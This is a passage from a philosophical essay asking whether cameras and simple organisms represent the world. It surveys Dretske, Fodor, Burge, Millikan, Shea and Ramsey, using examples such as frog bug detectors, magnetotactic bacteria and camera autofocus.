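A phone in a walker's pocket may count steps and convert them into a distance, and it would make the same kind of mistake as the ant if the walker wore stilts. But the phone goes wherever the walker goes, regardless of its count, whereas the ant turns round when its count runs out. A camera with a full memory card is like the phone, because it keeps traces of streets that are no longer in view but doesn't use them to coordinate anything. An autofocus that keeps tracking a cab while a bus hides it is a harder case, because it adjusts the lens to something it can't currently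 detect. It seems to meet the first two conditions, so anyone who denies that it represents the cab will have to rely on the third or add a fourth.

### Dretske's photograph

The ant can't sense its absent nest, but the pedestrian can see the cab. Dretske, who defined the information a signal carries about its source, thought the important change happens within perception, between seeing a thing and recognising it. He says sensory experience encodes information about a scene much as a photograph does. He means that the experience carries a great deal of information at once, mostly unsorted, not that there are little pictures in the head.

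Dretske's example is a brief glance around a well-lit room in which 28 people are in plain view. The viewer sees all 28, and the experience contains the information that there are 28, as would a photograph that someone could use to count them later. But the viewer doesn't count, and doesn't believe that there are 28. He likewise supposes that a two-year-old sees a daisy as well as an adult does, and lacks only the ability to form reliable beliefs from what it sees.

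Dretske calls the rich form of coding "analog" and the form a belief takes "digital". In his sense, a digital camera produces analog coding, even though the camera is digital in the engineering sense. A picture of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple, along with information about its colour, its size and the orange next to it. The belief "that is an apple" keeps only the first fact. Dretske considers this loss essential to recognition, because a system isn't responding to what apples have in common until it discards what distinguishes one from another.

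A scan of a handwritten letter on a 20 by 20 grid of black or white squares has $2^{400}$ possible states, so specifying it takes up to 400 bits. Naming the letter takes at most $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. A program that reads the letter has to treat an enormous number of scans as the same letter, even though they differ in size, slant and stroke thickness.

According to Dretske, the camera lacks the second stage. He calls the photograph-like coding in experience a representation in one sense, which makes it hard not to call a picture file one too. The difference is that something else in the person can select from the information in experience, while nothing in the camera selects from the file. $R$ cannot capture this difference, because it is zero both for the unprocessed pixels and for the recognition of an apple from how it looks now.

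However, discarding information is easy, and most cameras do some of it by design. The exposure meter extracts a single brightness value from the whole scene, and the camera uses that value to set its shutter. Dretske can exclude the meter because he also requires that a structure acquire its role through learning, but then learning, rather than the loss of information, separates the meter from a mind.

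### Crumpled shirts and paramecia

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn looked for the difference in the kind of property a creature can respond to. Fodor explained behaviour by internal representations, and critics asked him where such explanations stop. Silvers (1989) reports in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* that Fodor accepted that, without a principled line, he would have no good reason to deny that paper clips have mental states with content.

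Fodor used laws of nature to draw the line. Some properties are "nomic", meaning that they figure in laws. Brightness is nomic because laws connect the brightness of a light with the response of a receptor. Being a crumpled shirt is not a nomic property, since crumpled shirts come in many colours, fabrics and arrangements of folds, and no law of physics or of the senses is about them. People still recognise crumpled shirts easily. Since no law connects the shirt directly to their response, Fodor reasoned, they must respond to lawful properties such as edges and shading, and use these to represent the thing as a crumpled shirt.

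A paramecium, a single-celled pond animal, backs away when it bumps into something and sets off at a new angle. Laws connecting the contact with the movement can explain all of this without appealing to a representation. Fodor draws this conclusion in his 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations". A camera's sensor can be explained in the same way, since each photosite responds only to the amount of light in one band of wavelengths.

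Silvers calls the arguments provocative but holds that counterexamples leave them inconclusive. A coin-operated machine illustrates the difficulty. It accepts pound coins and rejects buttons and foreign money, yet being a pound depends on who minted the coin and under what authority, neither of which appears in the laws of physics. One could reply that the machine responds only to weight, diameter and metal, but someone who spots a crumpled shirt also responds, at least at first, to lawful properties of the light, and a long enough description of that light might explain the response equally well without mentioning shirts. To claim that the person responds to the shirt as a shirt, while the machine responds only to weight, we must already know that the person represents it as a shirt, which is what the criterion was supposed to establish.

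Facchin takes a simpler case from Ramsey. The rate at which a car's spark plugs fire depends on various positions of the pedals and on the cruise control. These share no physical feature that matters to the engine, but nobody explains the firing rate by saying that the plugs represent the driver's wishes. Responding in the same way to very different inputs is therefore not enough for representation, whether the requirement is Fodor's or Clark and Toribio's. That requirement would also count many current phone cameras as having representations, since they find and focus on faces, which differ in colour, angle, lighting and expression about as much as shirts do.

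### The same cab at two distances

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge looks for the line between sensing and representation within the senses themselves, without requiring beliefs, inferences or memory. He distinguishes states that merely register stimulation from states that present something in the world beyond it. Only the second kind can be accurate or inaccurate, so only they are perceptions. Burge thinks a sensory system perceives if and only if it has perceptual constancy, the capacity to respond to one distant property across large changes in the stimulation it causes. Adams and Maher summarise and criticise his theory in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*.

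Size is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a camera's focal length equals the width of 1,000 pixels, and it views a cab 1.5 metres high and 4.5 metres long from the side. The image of an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ is $h = 1000\,H/Z$ pixels high. Treating the cab's outline as a rectangle gives the following.

| Object | Real height | Distance | Height in the image | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
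| cab | 1.5 m | 10 m | 150 | 67,500 |
| same cab | 1.5 m | 30 m | 50 | 7,500 |
| 1:20 model | 7.5 cm | 0.5 m | 150 | 67,500 |

The pixel count falls to a ninth as the cab moves away, because it depends only on the angle an object takes up in the view. People looking at the three scenes would normally say that the first two contain a cab of the same size and that the third contains a toy.

One way to do this uses two eyes. If they are a distance $b$ apart, the image of an object is displaced between one eye and the other by $d = 1000\,b/Z$ pixels. Dividing the first formula by this one removes the unknown distance:

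$$H = b\,\frac{h}{d}$$

With $b = 6.5$ centimetres, the displacements are 6.5 pixels for the near cab, about 2.17 for the far cab and 130 for the toy. The rule gives $6.5 \times 150/6.5 = 150$ centimetres for the near cab, $6.5 \times 50/2.17 \approx 150$ for the far cab, and $6.5 \times 150/130 = 7.5$ for the toy. The answer stays the same when the cab moves away and changes when the toy replaces it.

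The rule can go wrong because it assumes that a single object produced both images. In a stereoscope, each eye looks at a separate card, and the viewer sees a full-sized cab where there are two small photographs. Burge thinks all constancy works this way. The light at the eye is never quite enough to establish what caused it, and the visual system reaches a definite answer because it operates in a way that favours the usual causes. He calls the regularities in this process "formation principles" and insists that they are not rules the perceiver consults. When the cause is unusual, the system responds as if it were the usual one, and the viewer misperceives.

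On this account, an ordinary camera has no state that keeps tracking the cab, because everything in it varies with the light on the chip. Burge disagrees directly with the view behind $R$, since he holds that a perceiver can represent the cab using only the present input. If both eyes' images count as sensor states, the two-eyed rule scores zero on $R$, even though Burge thinks perception begins with exactly what this rule achieves.

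Adams and Maher think Burge draws the line between sensing and representation in the wrong place. They first argue that a bodily response can also fail to match what it is supposed to indicate. Mammals shiver when their body temperature falls too low, for example, and shivering can misfire. Burge answers that perceptual constancy concerns something outside the body and separates how things are from how they appear. Adams and Maher reply that the image on the retina is not an appearance but something as real as the cab, only nearer. A system that tracks the cab rather than the image is tracking one real thing instead of another, and they see no reason why the distance to that thing should decide whether the system's state can be inaccurate.

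They also ask why variation in the stimulus should matter. A ball's outline is round from every side, while a cube's changes with the angle, yet it would be odd if people could represent the shape of cubes but not of balls. This second point seems weaker, because Burge only needs the system to be able to cope with variation, and the system that sees the ball can do that when it looks at a cube.

Adams and Maher's other main criticism is that constancy mechanisms routinely make mistakes. Experiments on frogs show how well these mechanisms work. Early researchers found cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark spots on the retina and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Later work showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot caused by a large, distant object, but do respond to a large spot caused by a small, close one. According to one summary that Adams and Maher quote, frogs therefore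 respond to an object's real size and not to the size of its image. They object that this is true only some of the time, because the response is still biased towards image size.

Psychologists call this under-constancy, and one can put a number on it. Suppose someone matches the cab at 30 metres to a nearby object 1.2 metres high. Perfect constancy would give 1.5 metres. A match to the image alone, with the cab at 10 metres as the standard, would give 0.5. The degree of constancy is then

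$$\frac{1.2-0.5}{1.5-0.5} = 0.7$$

where 1 means that the perceiver tracks the object and 0 that they track the image. A camera's pixel count scores 0.

Adams and Maher accept that the figure is below 1, since representations can be inaccurate. They object that a constancy mechanism can do nothing about its inaccuracy. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window can't shut itself, whereas a person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can act on the thought. Adams and Maher argue that a state has content of its own only if it belongs to a system that can respond to its own inaccuracies, even if it often doesn't. Constancy mechanisms are more like the window, but they may still contribute to representation as parts of a larger system, which Adams and Maher suggest could be social. Some evidence, which they treat as unsettled, indicates that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for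 false alarm calls.

The criticism is strongest against a stereo camera that applies the two-eyed rule. It has size constancy, and a stereoscope can fool it in a narrow sense, but it would stay fooled forever. Burge can exclude the camera anyway, because he requires perceptual states to have an evolved biological function of indicating something. On his account, constancy does little to distinguish perception from sensing in this case, since the camera has constancy and still doesn't perceive.

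The criticism is less convincing when applied to animals. An ant that has run the expected distance home without finding its nest starts a systematic search. According to *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, even small inaccuracies in the ant's compass or odometer can leave it well away from the entrance. The uncertainty should grow with the length of the trip, and ants change their behaviour in response to it. They thus have a way of dealing with error, although they never repair their odometers. But if any response to failure is enough, a camera also meets the standard when its autofocus overshoots and then moves back until the picture is sharp. Adams and Maher would presumably answer that sharpness is not accuracy, but they would need to explain why in their definition.

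In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) make a more specific proposal about error, which narrows the gap between the two sides. They start with a row of dominoes in which the first knocks over the second, and the second knocks over the third. The second domino's fall fully explains the third's, so there is no need to say that the second represents the first to the third. They argue that a state can represent something only if it can occur when that thing isn't there. For example, a rope can set off the same state in a walker as a snake would.

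They next ask why the state is about snakes when ropes also cause it. They answer that the walker takes a snake to have properties that are not on view, such as the ability to move and bite. If the thing turns out to be a rope, the walker can discover the mistake. They built a small simulated circuit to show how this could work for salt and sugar. A unit for salt comes on when the circuit receives "looking" and "white" together. The unit then predicts that "salty" will accompany "tasting". If "tasting" arrives without "salty", an error unit comes on and suppresses the salt unit. A second kind of error unit does the same when something unexpected arrives, such as a sweet taste.

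Here the white grains are in view, so this is perception of a present object. Yet most of what makes the state about salt is not in the present input, because nobody has tasted anything yet. $R$ would still not register this content, since the white grains fix the state of the salt unit. The circuit adds a commitment that a later input can contradict. An ordinary camera pointed at the same grains stores their whiteness, and no taste or later picture could contradict that record.

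## Error and function: what a state is for

Whether the ant on stilts made an error depends on whether its internal state is for measuring distance or only for counting strides, and watching the ant can't settle that. Philosophers had the same difficulty in the 1980s when they tried to explain what thoughts are about using only causes and correlations. Many of them turned to function, meaning what a state or part is for. The camera argument relies on a similar idea in premise 4, which is that a camera's internal states have no "functional specification".

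### The detector that is never wrong

On the simplest causal theory, a type of mental symbol is about whatever reliably causes it. Fodor called this the "crude causal theory", and Cummins begins from it in *Covariance II*. One problem for the theory is that things other than cats can make people think of cats.

The usual example is the frog, which has "bug detectors" in its eye. When a fly sets them off, the frog snaps at it. But the frog also snaps at a metal pellet of the right size, which most people would call a mistake.

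Suppose that a fly is in view 10 per cent of the time and a pellet another 10 per cent, never both at once, and that the cell fires whenever either is there. While the cell is firing, an observer who sees only the cell has one full bit of uncertainty about whether there is a fly. So

$$I(\text{cell};\text{fly}) \approx 0.469 - 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.27 \text{ bits}$$

$$I(\text{cell};\text{fly or pellet}) \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

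The frog's cell fires at metal pellets as well as flies, so its firing correlates far better with fly-or-pellet than with flies. If correlation determines what the cell represents, then it represents fly-or-pellet, and a frog that swallows pellets has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that triggers the cell, so the cell can never misrepresent. Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

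Besides lookalikes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several other unwanted causes of a brain state that is supposed to be about dogs. A drug, an electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" might produce the state when no dog is in view. And whenever somebody sees a dog, the pattern on the retina causes the state as much as the dog does.

One early remedy, from Dennis Stampe, was to count only what causes a state in normal conditions. Tree rings correspond to years of growth only if the weather is normal, and people rarely mistake a fox for a dog in good light at close range. But the retinal pattern also causes the state in good light, so the remedy doesn't rule it out as what the state represents. The remedy also requires a way to decide which conditions are normal. Dim light is normal for an owl, and it is hard to explain why without saying what its eyes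 are for.

### Dead pixels, lens flare and truthful sensors

Marstaller and colleagues think the possibility of error distinguishes representations from sensor readings, because information in sensors "always truthfully correlates with the environment". Ordinary camera faults provide a test of this claim.

A dead pixel gives the same reading whatever light falls on it. The reading has zero entropy, so it correlates with nothing and is neither true nor false of the light. Replying that a dead pixel is no longer a sensor would already assume a notion of function, because it makes being a sensor depend on doing a sensor's job.

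When the sun is just outside the frame, its light can bounce between the glass surfaces of the lens and leave pale discs across the picture, an effect called lens flare. The discs correlate well with the sun, and an experienced photographer can use them to work out roughly where it was. A pale patch in the file therefore correlates with a disjunction: either something pale was in that part of the scene, or a strong light was off to one side. Judged by this correlation, the picture contains no error, just as the frog's cell is not in error when judged by its correlation with fly-or-pellet.

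Random noise causes a different problem. Take again the sensor that misreads a lamp 20 per cent of the time, with the lamp equally likely to be on or off. How far a single reading $s$ shifts an observer towards the lamp's actual state $e$ is

$$\log_2\frac{p(e|s)}{p(e)}$$

For a correct reading this is $\log_2(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.68$ bits. For an incorrect one it is $\log_2(0.2/0.5) \approx -1.32$ bits, and the observer would have been better off not looking. The average is $0.8 \times 0.68 - 0.2 \times 1.32 \approx 0.28$ bits, which is the mutual information between sensor and lamp. Mutual information is never negative, and this may be what Marstaller and colleagues had in mind. But a correlation holds across a series of readings, and any single reading can still mislead.

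Their claim is true in one sense of "information". In Dretske's strict sense, whatever information a signal carries is true by definition, so the noisy sensor carries no information about the lamp. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller 2007) uses the word for whatever someone can learn from a thing's causal history. On this usage, a liar misrepresents the world but doesn't give false information. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Colleen can't have measles spots unless she has measles, although anyone can say falsely that she has it.

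Internal states carry information about their causes as reliably as a camera's photosites do. If a fever makes someone hallucinate a cab, for example, a doctor can learn about the fever from the hallucination. A state can be in error only if there is a standard it can fail to meet, and Marstaller and colleagues have not shown that internal states have such a standard while sensor states lack one.

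What counts as an error in a camera's image depends on what people want from it. Photographers treat lens flare as a defect, along with the bright specks that high-energy particles leave in an image. But some phone apps count those specks, with the lens covered, to estimate the level of radiation. The pixels and their causes are the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about a mercury thermometer, whose reading also depends on atmospheric pressure, so someone could use it as a pressure gauge. Nobody wants anything from the cell in the frog's eye in this way, so a theory of its content has to find the standard for error somewhere else.

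### Fodor: which causes depend on which

Fodor tried to do this without mentioning functions. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Foxes can make someone think "dog" only because dogs can, whereas dogs would still do so if nobody ever confused them with foxes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, a brain state "X" means X if it meets three conditions:

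1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If other things, Ys, also cause "X"s, they do so only because Xs do, and the dependence doesn't run in the opposite direction.
3. The dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

Pavlov's dogs show why the third condition is needed. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but saliva isn't a thought about food. The theory excludes this case because the bell would still make the dog salivate for a while if food stopped doing so.

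Flies and pellets both trigger the frog's cell because they are small, dark and moving. The pellets' effect on the cell does not depend on the flies' effect. If flies evolved to be pale, the frog would miss them and still snap at pellets. The law on which the others depend connects the cell with small dark moving things, or perhaps with spots on the retina. On Fodor's theory, this is therefore what the cell is about, and a frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly. The theory thus replaces an endless disjunction with a single content, but it eliminates the error it was meant to explain.

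For a camera, the corresponding law connects a photosite with the light that reaches it. A cab affects the pixels only through its light, so the pixel values would be about light, not cabs. Lens flare would not be an error, since the light did reach the photosite. Even this content is doubtful, because heat in the chip also adds charge, independently of light. This violates the second condition, so the pixel value means nothing.

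This result may not help those who think cameras don't represent, because Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have raised the same objection about brains. A well-placed electrode can probably set off almost any brain event, including one that dogs cause, and its power to do so doesn't depend on dogs' power to do so. If pixels lack content because heat can set them off, then thoughts lack content too. Critics also ask why a fox's effect on the brain should depend on a dog's effect. The obvious answer is that people mistake foxes for dogs, but that already assumes that the state means "dog".

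### Dretske: the function of indicating

The other main solutions are teleological theories, which hold that content depends at least partly on functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Dretske, who had earlier defined the information a signal carries, adopted this approach after seeing that information alone cannot account for error.

Dretske starts from a faulty doorbell, as Feser (2010) explains. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring doesn't carry the information that someone pressed the button. People still take it to mean that, because the bell's function is to signal when someone has. People give the bell this function, but Dretske proposed that biological needs can supply functions too, and he illustrated this with bacteria.

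Some marine bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field as a compass needle would. In the northern hemisphere the field also slopes downwards towards the north. In the simplest model of the field, its angle $I$ below the horizontal at latitude $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\tan I = 2\tan\lambda$$

so at 42 degrees north it slopes down at about 61 degrees. Bacteria that swim north along the field therefore swim down, away from the surface water, where the oxygen would kill them. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet above them the right way round, they swim up and die. Dretske's suggestion was that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free water is, so that near the bar magnet they misrepresent its direction.

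But one could equally say that the magnetosomes' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They still do this near the bar magnet, and the bacteria die only because the field there no longer points towards oxygen-free water. Both descriptions explain equally well how the magnetosomes kept earlier bacteria alive. Dretske recognised this, and came to think that such simple creatures may not misrepresent anything.

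In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske put more weight on how an indicator comes to control behaviour. Stich's "Building Belief" (1990) describes his example of a rat in a box with a light and a bar that delivers food only when the light is on. An internal state of the rat indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has no effect on bar-pressing. After training, it causes bar-pressing because it indicates that the light is on. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating this, and therefore represents it. If something other than the light later triggers the state, the rat misrepresents the light as being on.

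Natural selection can give a frog's internal states a function, as training does for a rat's. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, observes that Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, who described the frog's cells in 1959, named them after bugs even though their own experiments showed that the cells respond to small, dark, moving spots. Dretske's account would justify the name. The cells came to control the tongue because their firing correlated with the presence of bugs, so their function is to indicate bugs, and they misrepresent a pellet when they fire at one.

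Stich doubts that function can pick out a single content in this way. In the rat's box, the switch that turns on the light also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. It also indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich is willing to say that indicating this last fact isn't the state's function, but he has no idea how to choose among the rest.

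Even the question of what a state indicates may have no definite answer. In Stich's example, monarch butterflies taste foul, so birds learn to avoid them, and viceroys are harmless butterflies that look like monarchs. Where there are no viceroys, a bird's state indicates monarchs, and where viceroys are common it indicates monarch-or-viceroy. Stich imagines a region in which viceroys become steadily rarer from one end to the other. If a bird in the middle avoids a viceroy, it has either mistaken it for a monarch or correctly classed it as monarch-or-viceroy, and there seems to be no principled way to decide which. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory.

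Dretske's account supports the camera argument less than it seems to. He counts any system whose function is to indicate something as a representational system, and Stich's examples include the bent metal strip in a thermostat. By this standard, a camera's pixel values represent the light in the scene, because engineers put the sensor there to indicate it. According to *The Nature of Consciousness*, Dretske holds that gauges like these and natural systems both have elements with the function of indicating something, but people give gauges their functions, while natural systems have functions of their own. On this view, a camera lacks only the natural kind of representation.

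### Millikan and Shea: what successful behaviour requires

Dretske looks at how a state arises and asks which of its correlations it was recruited for. Ruth Millikan begins with the consumer, the part of a system that uses the state. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* explains her approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Vervets climb trees when they hear a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. The monkey that calls is the producer and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. A call is true when the consumers' response to it would help them survive. Climbing a tree helps if there is a leopard, so the call that makes them do it means that there is a leopard.

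This changes the conclusion about the bacteria. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain that, for Millikan, magnetosomes indicate the direction away from oxygen, not towards magnetic north. Swimming along the field helped bacteria only when it led to water without oxygen. The magnetosomes are therefore wrong near the bar magnet, even though they still correlate best with the field.

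In the frog, the consumers are the mechanisms that aim the tongue and swallow. They have helped frogs only when there was something nutritious in the right place, so the cell's firing means roughly that there is food there, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. The signal could even be false most of the time, as long as it was true often enough to keep frogs fed. That possibility is hard to reconcile with a theory based on reliable correlation.

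The objection to this kind of answer is that natural selection doesn't distinguish between descriptions of what a frog snaps at. In a pond without pellets, frogs that snap at small dark things and frogs that snap at food eat the same flies and leave the same number of offspring. Defenders such as Millikan and Karen Neander reply that the content depends on what explains the frogs' success. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the definition behind this reply, that the function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection recently favoured traits of that type. By this definition, darkness doesn't count, since it never nourished a frog. But the same reasoning suggests that being a fly matters only because flies are food, and the theorists disagree about how far to take it. In the discussion below *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that none of the informational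 or teleological accounts yields content as specific as people usually assume mental representations have.

For an ordinary camera, the question is which part, if any, is the consumer of the stored picture. The circuit that compresses the file uses the pixel values, but its success doesn't depend on whether they came from a cab in the street, a model of a cab or a random number generator. The people who look at the picture may well need it to be right about the street, but they aren't part of the camera. The autofocus is a better candidate. It measures how far out of focus the subject is and moves the lens accordingly, which produces a sharp picture only if the measurement is right. When the autofocus locks onto a dirty window instead of the cab behind the glass, the lens ends up in the wrong place.

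Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines elements of both approaches. He first asks what outcome a system reliably achieves. The outcome must be robust, meaning the system can produce it from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Something must also have stabilised it, and Shea recognises three natural processes that can do this: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the organism's own persistence. He then looks inside the system for states whose correlations with the world explain how it achieves the outcome. A state's content is the correlation that directly explains this, without relying on a further correlation.

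For the frog, this account suggests that the cell represents food, or something close to it. Frogs reliably catch and swallow prey from many positions and in many kinds of light, which has kept them alive. The cell's correlation with food in a certain direction explains this success directly, while its correlation with dark spots helps explain it only because dark spots in ponds are usually edible.

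An ordinary camera's file is again a poor candidate for representation, because the camera does not use the picture to bring about anything in the street. The camera's autofocus, however, robustly produces sharp images of near and distant subjects in bright and dull light. Natural selection did not give it this function, but Shea also accepts outcomes that a designer intended the system to produce. On his account, then, the autofocus represents something about distance.

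### Ramsey's firing pin

All these theories are attempts to specify which content a state has. William Ramsey, in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, asks whether a state like the frog's does anything that justifies calling it a representation at all. In the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he imagines a scientist who announces a representational theory of disease, in which the "representations" are viruses and bacteria doing what they always do. They explain the illness, but not by representing anything. Ramsey thinks much of neuroscience is in a similar position, because it applies the word "representation" to any state that responds reliably to some condition.

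His examples are hard to dismiss. The firing pin of a gun has to move when someone pulls the trigger in order to do its job, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. An automatic tap's infrared sensor turns on the water when hands appear, doing the job of the handle on an ordinary tap. Saying that the sensor recognises the hands adds nothing to the explanation of how the tap works.

Ramsey argues that Dretske's requirement of a function doesn't help distinguish representation from reliable response. Someone may plant a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench in the afternoon. The shadow depends on the position of the sun, and the planter chose the spot because of that dependence. But the tree's function is to provide shade, not to indicate where the sun is, even though somebody else might use the same shadow as a sundial. So a thing can have a function because it responds reliably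 to a condition without having the function of representing that condition.

Morgan's reply is probably the best. He points out that the conclusion is too strong, because the tree shows only that a useful dependence isn't sufficient for representation. The frog's cell might still qualify for some further reason. Fruit flies, for example, have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them stay cool, as the tree does for the person on the bench, but those neurons may also inform the fly about where the heat is. Dretske also required more than a useful dependence. He required the state to control behaviour whose success depends on the thing it indicates, and the person on the bench isn't using the shadow to deal with the sun's position.

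Morgan's main argument turns Ramsey's own standard against him. Ramsey accepts internal models as real representations, and his example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car gets round an S-shaped road. The groove has the same structure as the road and guides the car along it. But states that respond by degrees also share a structure with what they respond to. A one-metre post casts a shadow of length

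$$L = \frac{1}{\tan\alpha}$$

metres when the sun is at an angle $\alpha$ above the horizon: 0.58 metres at 60 degrees, 1 metre at 45 and 1.73 at 30. The order of the lengths mirrors the order of the angles, which is why a sundial can work. The metal strip in a thermostat mirrors temperature in the same way. Morgan takes the best account of internal models to be the psychologist Randy Gallistel's, which requires a structural match, causes that maintain it, and a role in guiding behaviour towards the thing matched. Reliable responders can meet all these conditions. If the groove in the toy car is a representation, Ramsey has no good reason to exclude the frog's cell.

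This seems right, but Morgan himself concludes that representations of this kind are not distinctively mental, since they also occur in plants. Someone who argues that the frog's state is a representation therefore still has to explain what makes a state part of a mind. Philosophers disagree about whether to address this by setting a stricter condition for what counts as a representation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* uses "liberals" for those who accept that a state can represent even if it only passes a specific stimulus on to a specific response, and "chauvinists" for those who deny it.

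Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* offers another explanation of why it seems absurd to say that firing pins represent anything. It proposes that scientists talk of representations only in things they see as organisms, with goals and behaviour that serves those goals. A frog fits this description easily, unlike a gun. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that wandered around collecting soda cans, is an intermediate case, so people vary in their willingness to say that it represents cans. This may well be how scientists talk, but Akagi is explicit that the account concerns when people ascribe representations, not when systems have them. It therefore can't settle whether a camera differs from a frog or merely looks less like an animal.

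A simple camera fairly clearly meets two of Gallistel's three conditions and fails the third. The photosites match the pattern of light in structure, and the light causes the match. But nothing then uses the match to guide behaviour towards the scene, whereas a firing pin does affect the bullet.

### The camera's specification

Premise 4, that a camera's internal states have no functional specification, is false if taken literally. A camera's engineers write down what every value in the file is supposed to correspond to and how large an error they will accept. A dead pixel is wrong, not just disappointing, in the same sense as a petrol gauge that shows half full because the float in the tank has stuck.

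The natural defence is that such functions yield only derived content. Müller takes this view of the thermostat, whose metal strip represents temperature for the people who put it there. If they used the strip for something else, it would seem to lose that function. He compares it with the Weather Rock, a stone hanging from a tree in Melbourne beside a sign explaining that when the rock is wet, it is raining. The rock's wetness carries information about the weather, but it represents the weather only because somebody put up the sign.

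This defence confuses two ways a state can get its content from people. People can give a state its content directly, as they do with the Weather Rock or the order of the colour channels in a picture file. Or they can give a system a job and leave the content to follow from how the system does it. The thermostat gets its content in the second way. If its owner dies and the house stands empty, the strip still switches the heating on when it bends, and does so at the wrong temperature if it has warped, without anyone reading it. The thermostat exists partly because of people, but they needn't have decided what any of its states mean. An engineer could build a working autofocus by trial and error and be wrong about which signal inside it tracks distance.

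It also does not seem to matter in general that a function comes from people. Breeders and shepherds have shaped sheepdogs for their own purposes, but no one thinks that a sheepdog's perception of sheep gets its content from the shepherd. One may reply that the dog had eyes and a life of its own before the shepherd trained it. That is a good reply, but it relies on a fact about the dog, not on a general rule that human purposes produce only derived content.

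Marstaller and colleagues have a particular reason not to adopt such a rule. They offer the correlation between $R$ and fitness as evidence that $R$ reflects "functional purpose", and in their simulation fitness means catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The experimenters decided what would count as success, just as a camera maker decides which sensor designs pass a test and go into production. Unlike the camera's design, the agents' wiring came from selection among random variants and not from an engineer, but this difference concerns how the agents came to do their job. If functions that people choose don't count, it is unclear why the agents' states have content and the camera's do not.

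The opposite response is that a designed function is enough, as Shea's account allows. Designed function even handles one kind of error better than evolved function does. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have trouble accounting for errors that occur every time. For example, perhaps nothing in the world has the colours that people see. If the experience of red has always been false, its truth can't explain why evolution kept it. Designed functions avoid this difficulty because the engineers' specification sets the standard for error. If a factory fits the wrong filter to every camera of a new model, all of them get the colour of red cabs wrong by that standard, even in their first pictures.

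A designer's general intentions do not by themselves rule out particular content for a camera, even though no engineer was thinking of this cab in this street. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* grant that the purpose of a camera is not to take any particular picture, but add that whatever enables people to use language must have general purposes too, so these purposes are mostly not the contents people care about. If general purposes ruled out particular contents, they would rule them out for language as well as for cameras. They would also rule them out for a frog's perception of a particular fly, since the frog's ancestors never encountered that fly.

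A camera can have designed functions without being a perceiver. The photosites' function is to measure light, and they still do this correctly when lens flare adds stray light. The flare does make the picture defective, since makers coat lenses to keep stray light out and people want to see the scene. But the picture is defective as a product for viewers, like a badly printed map. No part of a simple camera depends on the picture being right. Premise 4 would be more accurate if it said this instead of denying that the camera has a functional specification.

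Even the corrected premise doesn't cover every part of a modern camera. Autofocus relies on its own measurement of distance, and when that measurement is wrong, it fails to perform its function. Because it has a function, anyone who denies that it represents distance would have to argue that a sharp picture is the photographer's goal, not the camera's, and that this rules out representation.

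## Goals of the system itself

Whether the autofocus represents distance depends partly on whose goal it is to get a sharp picture. Premise 4 seems to address this, since it makes what a representation is about depend on the goals of the system, but no goal appears in the measure $R = I(E;M|S)$. If somebody reversed the scoring for an evolved agent that had got all 80 decisions right, so that it should have avoided the small blocks and caught the large ones, the agent would now have all 80 wrong. $R$ would stay the same, because the agent's recorded behaviour would not have changed. Goals mattered only earlier, when Marstaller and colleagues decided which agents would leave copies and which features of the world to include in $E$.

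### What a goal might contribute

Premise 4 could be read as any of three claims, which need different support. One is that goals select which features a system represents. A frog has no use for the shapes of clouds, so its brain may well carry little information about them. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes a claim of this kind, that the internal structure that matters is whatever serves viability, prediction or control. This claim is plausible but weak. A birdwatcher's goals explain why her notebook is about birds and not beetles, but not how the word "wren" comes to mean wrens.

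A stronger claim is that goals determine what a state means. Two agents might each have a node that activates when a small block approaches. If one agent eats small blocks and the other has to avoid them, the node might mean "food" in the first and "danger" in the second. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Kevin Mitchell holds a similar view. He proposes that neuroscientists stop matching firing patterns to contents and look instead for relations between an organism and its environment that are good or bad for its survival.

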